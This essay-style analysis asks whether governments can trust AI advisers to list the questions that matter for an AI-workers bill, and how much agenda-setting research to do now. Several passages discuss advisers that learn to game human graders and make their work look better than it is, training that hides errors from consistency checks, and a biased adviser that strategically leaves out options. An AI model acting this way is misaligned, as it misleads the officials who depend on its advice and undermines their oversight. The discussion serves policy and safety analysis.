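The estimates so far assume that the adviser's list reflects a real search. Wei Dai doubts that people could tell whether it does. In the exchange about the $1 billion, somebody had proposed training AI systems on philosophical and strategic problems so that they would make progress months earlier. Dai replied that this could backfire badly, because people can currently assess progress on such problems only by human judgement, and gaming that judgement may be easier for AIs than making real progress. Dai added that people's overconfidence makes the danger worse, and that researchers who use language models as judges in training constantly meet the same problem.

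An adviser trained on human grades can learn to make its work look better than it is, and lists of questions are especially open to this problem. Suppose a company trains its adviser by having experts grade its lists. Finding an important question that nobody has thought of takes a long search, and raises the grade by one point if the expert recognises the question's value. Clear headings and a paragraph on how thorough the search was may also raise the grade by one point, without any searching. Although the expert can mark down a silly question, she can't mark down the omission of one she hasn't thought of either. Over thousands of rounds, the adviser will get better at whatever raises grades with the least effort, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

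Gorbett and colleagues give a small example of how training can hide an error without removing it. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so a person can detect the error without knowing the right answer. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. But the check works only on models that contradict themselves. A model trained to treat such pairs consistently will accept one claim and reject the other, even when it has them the wrong way round, and the check then finds almost nothing.

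A minister could test her adviser the same way, by asking whether the list covers every important risk and then, in a new conversation, whether it leaves an important one out. If the adviser said yes both times, one answer would have to be wrong. If it said yes to only one question, she would learn only that its answers were consistent. An adviser can pass this test easily by ending its list of options with "some other arrangement", which makes the list exhaustive in the same way that "all other problems" does on the fault tree.

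The obvious way to address Dai's worry is to grade advisers on results. A company could take a hundred old laws that went wrong, give the adviser only the documents that existed before each vote, and reward it for raising the question that turned out to matter, but not for listing headings. The adviser must not have read what happened next, so the company would need models trained on older text, or laws too obscure for anyone to have written about. The bigger difficulty is that this trains advisers for problems that have already shown up, and no such test can include the questions that matter most for the next thousand years. Slovic and colleagues list slow, cumulative effects among the things that experts overlook, and give acid rain as their example.

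An adviser with a good record on old laws would still be far more trustworthy than one that had only pleased its judges. The minister could also use the record to estimate the chance of "all other problems" better than she could by intuition. If an unlisted question caused serious trouble in 15 of 100 earlier laws, she could start from 15% and raise it for a bill as unusual as this one.

### An expert who chooses what to mention

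An adviser might also leave out a question on purpose. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, worked out what a biased expert would hide from a principal who doesn't know all the options. The expert chooses which options to mention, without saying anything false, and the principal then decides which of them to allow.

Suppose the contractor that advises the government on staffing also earns money from every AI worker it supplies. A staffing scheme sets the share of a department's work that AI workers do, and the ministers choose which schemes to permit. The contractor then learns how well the work suits AI workers and picks one of the permitted schemes. The contractor's preferred share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the ministers always prefer a share ten percentage points lower. One of the cases Auster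 and Pavoni solve gives the following result.

1. Ministers who knew of every scheme would permit any share up to 80%.
2. The contractor does best if it mentions all the schemes except those between about 72% and 88%.
3. The ministers can now stop at 72% or permit 88% as well. Each is equally far from the 80% they would have chosen, and the model assumes that they settle a tie in the contractor's favour.
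4. When the work suits AI workers well, the contractor therefore gets 88% instead of 80%.

The contractor hides the moderate schemes and reveals the extreme ones. The ministers see what looks like a frank account of a wide range of options, and they can't infer anything from the contractor's silence about the middle. Someone who knew that moderate schemes existed might wonder why nobody had proposed one. Auster and Pavoni show that a principal who could imagine every option, and was only unsure which were available, would permit the whole range up to some limit, and the contractor would gain much less from leaving out the middle.

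The outcome depends on what the ministers already know. If one of them has heard of the 80% scheme, the contractor gains nothing by hiding the others and reveals them all. If she has heard of an 85% scheme instead, the contractor can hide only the schemes between 75% and 85%. Knowing of a 20% scheme makes no difference. An agenda written in advance therefore doesn't have to be complete to keep a biased adviser honest, but it does have to include the options that matter most, and the people writing it may not know which those are.

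There is some evidence that experts behave like this. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian investors. Those who knew less about finance reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, and they saw the products on offer as more extreme. The survey relied on the investors' own accounts, and advisers may have had innocent reasons to show beginners fewer products.

The wording of the rules also affects what the contractor discloses. If the ministers list only the schemes they forbid, the contractor can use any scheme they have never heard of, so it has no reason to mention one. A clause that lets the contractor propose new schemes later can benefit the ministers, according to Auster and Pavoni, but it also gives the contractor a reason to hold some back at the start.

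An adviser with no stake in the result has no motive to leave questions off the list. But a government may struggle to find one for questions about AI workers, since the companies that make advisers may also sell the workers. Hiring a second adviser with the opposite bias would help. For example, a trade union's AI adviser would point out the 80% scheme that the contractor left out. Two advisers with opposed interests could still both leave out a question that neither side wants raised, such as whether the government needs either adviser.

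### Comparing the list with what people would write

It is hard to see what is missing from any list, whoever wrote it. People drew the fault trees that misled the students and mechanics. Heuer describes people as "rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities", and Slovic and colleagues give many examples. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. Farmers were widely using the pesticide DDT before scientists had considered its side effects.

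Experts are also poor judges of their own blind spots. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each range really had a 50% chance.

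So it would be unfair to reject the advisers' list because nobody can show that it is complete. The ministers should compare it with the list they would have used otherwise. In the earlier example, the officials found 21 of the 70 important questions, the AI advisers found 46, and together they found 53. The ministers don't need to know the total to see that the advisers found more than twice as many questions as the officials, so the comparison avoids the problem with capture-recapture. If the two sides' questions are about equally important, the ministers should clearly use the advisers' list, and should add the officials' questions if writing them took little work.

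The comparison can still be wrong if having the adviser's list changes what people do. Slovic and colleagues mention that dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on land that can still flood, so the average yearly damage ends up higher than before. Similarly, a government that used to expect surprises and kept its laws easy to change might stop doing so once it had an excellent list of 46 questions, and then do more damage with 24 questions missing than it used to do with 49 missing.

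Different AI advisers could also leave the same important question off every government's agenda, and no single government would notice. Something similar happened when Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants presumably suited none of the jobs, so not all of the models' agreement was a mistake. But even if each government's list were better than the one its own officials would have written, there might be no country left to ask the missing question first and show the others why it mattered.

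## How much present work on the agenda is still worth doing

Asking an AI adviser which questions to ask will probably work for some governments and fail for others, and nobody can say in advance which. People now choosing what to research have to decide under that uncertainty whether to spend the next few years finding questions for future ministers, or do something else and trust the adviser to find them.

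### Research just in time

*Which questions can't we punt?*, the memo on what AI strategy researchers can postpone, offers a detailed rule for making that bet. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted the memo on the EA Forum on 23 February 2026. Under the rule, researchers should work just in time, asking which decisions people will face over the next few years and what those people need to know to decide well, and leaving most other questions for later.

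"Later" means after the world's capacity for strategic research has grown about a hundredfold. The memo's guess of five years, counted from the date of the post, puts that in early 2031, with a range from August 2027 to early 2041.

Vaintrob and colleagues assume that a question mainly about what happens after that can wait, unless someone has a definite reason to think otherwise. A subject's importance and neglect aren't reason enough. The rule applies to particular fields roughly as follows.

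| Field | Postpone | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | How exactly companies should respond when AI systems report on their own states | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, and which early decisions will stick |
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead on to later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Some scoping, useful concepts and perhaps coalitions |
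| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would make a misaligned AI prefer a deal to sabotage | Whether AI systems that can make deals will arrive before people want such deals |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups, and coalitions against later ones |

They make exceptions for research that would help AI take over strategic work sooner or do it better, and for concepts that AI may be slow to replace. Reasoning backwards from the distant future also seems too unreliable to them, so they would look no further than about the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold.

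The rule postpones only some of the work on the AI workers bill. Spending 2027 on the details of AI workers' pensions would be a waste of time. But companies may settle who owns AI workers through their licence agreements well before 2031, and that default could be hard to undo, so the question of ownership belongs in the right-hand column.

The rule also works only on questions that someone has already thought of, since nobody can postpone an unknown question or notice that it is urgent. One of the current priorities Vaintrob and colleagues list is to ask whether they have missed any early challenge, and they suggest ways of looking for one. For example, researchers could imagine that an intelligence explosion began a year ago and has gone badly wrong, and ask what they wish they had understood earlier. So even people committed to postponing questions have to do some agenda-setting now,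 at least for the next few years.

A companion post, *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, asks what sane, competent adults would find out before the transition to advanced AI. One answer is which questions they could safely leave to AI systems. The post treats which questions people *ought* to answer themselves as a separate problem, and a better adviser doesn't remove it. The ministers might decide that only people should settle whether AI workers can vote, even if an AI would reason about it better.

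### A discount for later help

In the comments under the memo, Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, accepted that the argument holds for any topic that is certain to get more than 100 times as much work before anyone needs the results. But he is very unsure which topics those are.

Let r be the chance that the later work arrives in time. If it does, work done today keeps about 1% of its value, and if it doesn't, it keeps all of it. On average it keeps

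(1 − r) + r/100,

which is close to 1 − r. An even chance of later help therefore cuts the value of present work roughly in half, and a 90% chance cuts it to about a tenth.

Ord concludes that timing should be one factor in choosing a topic, but shouldn't rule topics out. A person's best project on one subject can easily be more than twice as good as their best project on another. A philosopher might do three times as much good by working on AI ownership as by forecasting next year's AI industry, if no later help were coming. At r = 0.5, ownership would still be 1.5 times as good, so she should choose it, but at r = 0.9 she should switch to forecasting.

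The calculation for a whole field depends on how quickly returns diminish. Ord assumes logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra year's work is inversely proportional to the amount already done.

1. Suppose that x years of work on a topic bring a benefit proportional to ln x. One more year then adds about 1/x.
2. Take two equally important topics. AI will certainly not reach the first in time, and has a chance r of reaching the second. An extra year is worth 1/x₁ on the first and about (1 − r)/x₂ on the second.
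3. The field does best when those are equal, so x₂ = (1 − r) × x₁.

If 40 researchers started from nothing, about 13 should work on the second topic at r = 0.5, and about 4 at r = 0.9. Ord points out that this is more effort than it would take to produce the quick first-pass answers that the memo recommends for postponed questions.

Past work also counts towards x. Suppose people have spent 100 years of work on the first topic and two on the second. Even at r = 0.9, the second should have had ten, so the next researcher should work on the second topic. Economic rights for AI workers may be similarly neglected, since hardly anyone has studied them.

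Ord wasn't sure how best to relax the assumption that AI gives either overwhelming help or none. One option is to assume that research has logarithmic returns. If later researchers add k times as much work as people have done so far, an extra year of work today keeps 1/(1 + k) of its value, which is 25% when k is 3. Suppose there is a half chance of 100 times as much work, a quarter chance of three times as much and a quarter chance of none. Present work then keeps about 32% of its value on average.

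### Do lists have logarithmic returns?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician turned futurist who writes for Forethought, thinks logarithmic returns are a good starting assumption for research, where people often don't know what the best approach looks like. He thinks they fit less well when people understand the possible actions and mostly care about their direct effects.

The returns to finding questions may diminish faster than logarithmically. Once one paper has warned that companies could copy AI workers to win elections, a second paper with the same warning adds little, except by reaching more readers. Suppose each month of searching finds half the questions still missing. The value of another month then halves every month, so a discount to a tenth has the same effect as about 3.3 months of searching already done. If eight months of searching is right for a topic that AI will never reach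 in time, about 4.7 months is right for a topic with r = 0.9. That is over half as much work, whereas under logarithmic returns it would be a tenth.

So someone who strongly expects later help has reason to stop the search sooner, but little reason to skip it, as long as the easy questions are found first. If an important question takes two years of conceptual work to find, the first few months may produce nothing, and a high r could mean the whole project isn't worth starting.

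### Planning for the worlds without help

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but thought it could mislead. Research done now on a late-stage topic matters mainly in worlds where AI doesn't help in time, so researchers should perhaps plan explicitly for those worlds instead of only discounting the work. Those worlds would probably be worse than others, but people today might have either more or less influence over them.

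The result can change a lot depending on how much good the work would do in a world without AI help. If r is 0.9, the work keeps about 30% of its value if it would do three times as much good there as Ord's calculation assumes, and about 3% if it would do only a third as much. Cotton-Barratt was unsure which is more likely, and considered this question more relevant than the size of the discount.

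The ministers' case shows why present work on the agenda could have more or less influence in a world without help. In that world, perhaps the companies that supply AI workers keep their best systems for themselves, and eight officials have a month to prepare the bill. An old list of questions could be the best guide those officials have. But a government that disorganised may never find the list, or may ignore it.

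Planning for such a world also changes what researchers should write. The eight officials might read a two-page list of questions, with the reason each matters and a suggested cautious default for any they can't study in time, but they won't read a 400-page treatise on digital property.

Ord agreed that this reasoning is technically correct but didn't see a clear difference in the result. A researcher who has already chosen a late-stage topic can easily imagine that no advanced AI advice will arrive, but that thought is harder to use when choosing between topics. Ord and Cotton-Barratt also agreed that changing whether the help arrives at all could be important.

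### Whether the chance can exceed 90%

They disagreed about how high r can go. Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a great deal of AI analysis will happen before an issue becomes critical, except on a few topics. A company might keep the best tools to itself. People might need the analysis earlier than expected, because ideas take time to spread. Or AI might become superb at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

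Cotton-Barratt doubted that 90% is so hard to exceed. Some things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others. AI may not help with a task as soon as it is able to, but betting on its help seems safe by the time that help is very easy to get. He compares this to the position of people before the industrial revolution, who might reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anybody reached the Moon.

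The dispute matters because the formula is sensitive to small changes in r when r is close to 1. Present work keeps about 11% of its value at r = 0.9, but only 2% at r = 0.99.

Cotton-Barratt's analogy works well for any decision that requires a huge industry to exist first. It is weaker for the bill, because ownership of AI workers needs only a licence agreement, and the progress that would produce a good adviser also produces the workers. A company might sell a million AI bookkeepers years before any AI gives reliable advice on who should own them. For questions like this, Ord's limit seems about right or even a little high.

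The memo's dates support the same conclusion. If the five-year guess is a median, there is only an even chance that research capacity will have grown a hundredfold by early 2031. For a decision due then, r can't be much above 50%, however good AI eventually becomes. For a decision due in 2050, the dates would allow a much higher r.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for a community's portfolio of work than for one person's choices. Some researchers could prepare questions for a bill in 2029 while others improve the advice that ministers will get in 2040, and neither group would have to be sure of its date.

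### Odds for the meta-question

The discount applies to questions as well as answers. If s is the chance that the adviser supplies a question the ministers would otherwise have missed, present work on the agenda keeps a share 1 − s of its value. Assume for now that the adviser's answer arrives in time, and give the other five premises of the reply these illustrative chances:

- 0.9 that the request has a useful answer
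- 0.8 that somebody makes it and listens
- 0.8 that the adviser can find the question
- 0.8 that the asker's framing doesn't spoil the list
- 0.8 that somebody notices a gap if there is one

If the five premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold, s, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.37. Present work on the agenda then keeps 63% of its value. If there is also only an 80% chance that the answer arrives in time, the work keeps 71%.

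That is much more than research on answers keeps under Ord's method, which is about a tenth of its value at r = 0.9. Both results can be right, because an adviser can be excellent at answering and still never receive the request.

But the premises are almost certainly not independent. A careful government is more likely to ask its adviser which questions to ask, describe its aims fairly and look for gaps. A good adviser also helps with several premises at once, since it may raise a question unprompted, correct a slanted brief and warn that its list is incomplete.

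Suppose three-quarters of governments are careful and have a 95% chance of meeting each of the last four premises, while the rest are careless and have a 35% chance. Across all governments, the average for each premise is still 80%. But s is now

0.9 × (0.75 × 0.95⁴ + 0.25 × 0.35⁴) ≈ 0.55,

and present work keeps 45% of its value instead of 63%. Multiplying the averages made the reply look worse than it is.

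The premises could also work against each other. A polished list from a very capable adviser might make ministers less inclined to look for gaps. The five chances alone allow any value of s from 0.1, if the failures never overlap, to 0.8, if they overlap as much as possible. Multiplying the five guesses and reporting 37% without mentioning this range would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

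In the same example, s is about 0.73 for careful governments and 0.01 for careless ones. Only a quarter of governments are careless, but they account for 55% of the remaining value of present work because the adviser almost never helps them. But they are also less likely to read a list from 2026, which is another form of Cotton-Barratt's doubt about influence. If they use the list a third as often as careful governments do, present work keeps only about 28% of the value it would have if every government used the list and no adviser existed.

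### What can't wait for the adviser

The sixth premise, that the answer arrives in time, is false for some questions no matter how capable the adviser is. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set out when people should and shouldn't leave a problem to aligned superintelligence. They oppose the common view that an aligned AI would solve every other problem, so everything depends on alignment.

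Some challenges come before a trustworthy AI adviser does. If companies start selling AI workers in 2028 and the adviser arrives in 2031, ministers must do without it for three years. This reason for working on the agenda now is a little weaker than it looks, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking about superintelligence, and ministers could get useful advice from much less capable systems before superintelligence arrives.

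Other problems come later but have to be dealt with early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why a window of opportunity might close: precedents, time lags and the veil of ignorance.

Early decisions can set precedents that people then build on. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that early protocols such as TCP/IP and early laws such as Section 230, the American statute on website liability, still shape the internet. Very little comparable thought has gone into AI agents. If thousands of businesses have bought AI workers as property by 2031, an adviser that then suggests asking about ownership will be raising the right question with people who could lose a great deal from the answer.

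*Time lags* matter because an adviser can think faster but can't make a parliament meet more often. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine nearly a month after the company announced its trial results. A possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Suppose a law on AI workers must be in force by 2033, and it takes two years to build support and three to pass and implement. Somebody must then raise the question by 2028, so the ministers can wait for the adviser only if it arrives by then.

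The lag could even matter more as AI improves. To illustrate how technology might advance faster than people can respond, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's inventions arriving while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think superintelligent advisers could help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people could make good decisions. If a cabinet needs six months to take in a question, an adviser that finds it in a minute doesn't save much time.

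Before an intelligence explosion, no country or company can be sure of winning, so each has some reason to agree to share power afterwards. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. MacAskill and Moorhouse think power-sharing agreements are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. This is probably the best reason not to wait, because greater intelligence doesn't weaken it. Even if a perfect adviser told the winner in 2035 that sharing power was the most important question, the winner could agree and still refuse to share it.

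Vaintrob and colleagues would leave the division of galaxies for later, when people will have better advice, but MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing institutions for space early. They calculate that the minimum energy needed to send 10 billion one-kilogram probes to other galaxies at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. If star systems are also easy to defend, whoever arrives first might keep them indefinitely.

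Both could be right about different parts of the problem. Nobody needs to know today how many galaxies each country should get, and an adviser could work out a better formula later. But an agreement that no one may seize space resources before a fair division would be easier to reach now, while nobody knows who would seize them. The just-in-time rule is compatible with this, since Vaintrob and colleagues allow that coalitions may be worth building early. A researcher who crossed space off the list, though, would overlook the agreement.

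### Finding questions, or changing who asks and who answers

The last reason MacAskill and Moorhouse give is that people today can affect when superintelligent help arrives, how good it is and who has access to it. So besides working on the agenda now or leaving it to the adviser, people can work on making the adviser more useful.

The most familiar kind of work is *listing* questions that ministers could easily overlook. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise several, including which preferences a company may give to a being it creates. They point out that developers will have an incentive to train AI systems to prefer servitude, or to deny that they can feel anything. Ministers who planned to ask AI workers whether they mind being owned would need to know this first, because the employer might have had them trained to give a particular answer.

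Work on *who asks* makes it more likely that the right people will ask a good adviser which questions to ask. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing bureaucracy that makes it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties in many countries. They also suggest raising awareness of an intelligence explosion, so that decision makers need less time to catch up when one begins. For the AI workers' bill, such work might mean letting the labour ministry consult an AI about confidential drafts.

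Work on *the adviser* improves its list of questions. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026) describes personal assistants that help people act in line with their long-term values, and tools that use automated forecasting and scenario planning to show trends and risks. *AI for civilizational sanity* (Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, Forethought) discusses using AI to track reliability. A minister with such a tool might learn that her adviser was excellent on wages but had repeatedly overlooked elections.

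The earlier figures allow a rough comparison, starting from s = 0.37. Let p be the chance that a question reaches the ministers without the adviser's help, and let v be the value of answering it. Suppose that listing the question now raises p from 0.3 to 0.8.

| Present work | What it changes | Gain for each question affected |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Raises p from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.32 × v |
| Who asks | Raises the chance that somebody asks from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.03 × v |
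| The adviser | Raises the chances of finding questions, resisting bad framing and noticing gaps from 0.8 to 0.9 each | 0.11 × v |

Listing does the most for any single question, but it affects only the questions that someone can already name. Getting people to ask the adviser and improving the adviser also help with questions that nobody has thought of yet. On these figures, getting people to ask is better than listing if it affects more than about ten times as many questions of similar value, and improving the adviser is better if it affects more than about three times as many. Both conditions seem likely to hold for a government that will pass hundreds of laws on unfamiliar technology.

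The table leaves out how much effort each option takes, and including it might reverse the order. Describing one neglected question may take a philosopher a month. Raising the chance that cabinets everywhere ask the meta-question by ten percentage points could take an organisation many years, and most attempts would probably fail.

It also leaves out what would happen anyway. Cotton-Barratt expects AI tools for strategic thinking to be in use before most of AI's radical effects arrive, partly because enough people will want to build them. If that is right, a few extra researchers may only bring them forward by some months. AI companies have a commercial reason to make their advisers better at spotting problems, but much less reason to pay somebody to write down questions about who should own AI workers. That favours listing questions over general improvements to the adviser, though outsiders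 could still add something companies neglect, such as training advisers to question the terms of a request.

Another reader of the memo wondered whether Forethought should do strategic research at all, or should focus entirely on handing it over to AI. The same reader suggested that doing some of the research is useful because it teaches people what good work looks like, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. Someone who has spent six months looking for neglected questions about AI workers will be a much better judge of an AI adviser's list of questions than someone who has only read about the subject.

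The useful step that takes the least work is therefore probably a short, broad search, which would take the few dozen people in the field months at most. They could write a page on each question and mark those that become harder to act on with time, such as ownership by default. Those questions need provisional answers and political support now. For most of the others, a page may be enough, and the field would do better to spend another year getting governments to consult a good adviser before they draft their laws.
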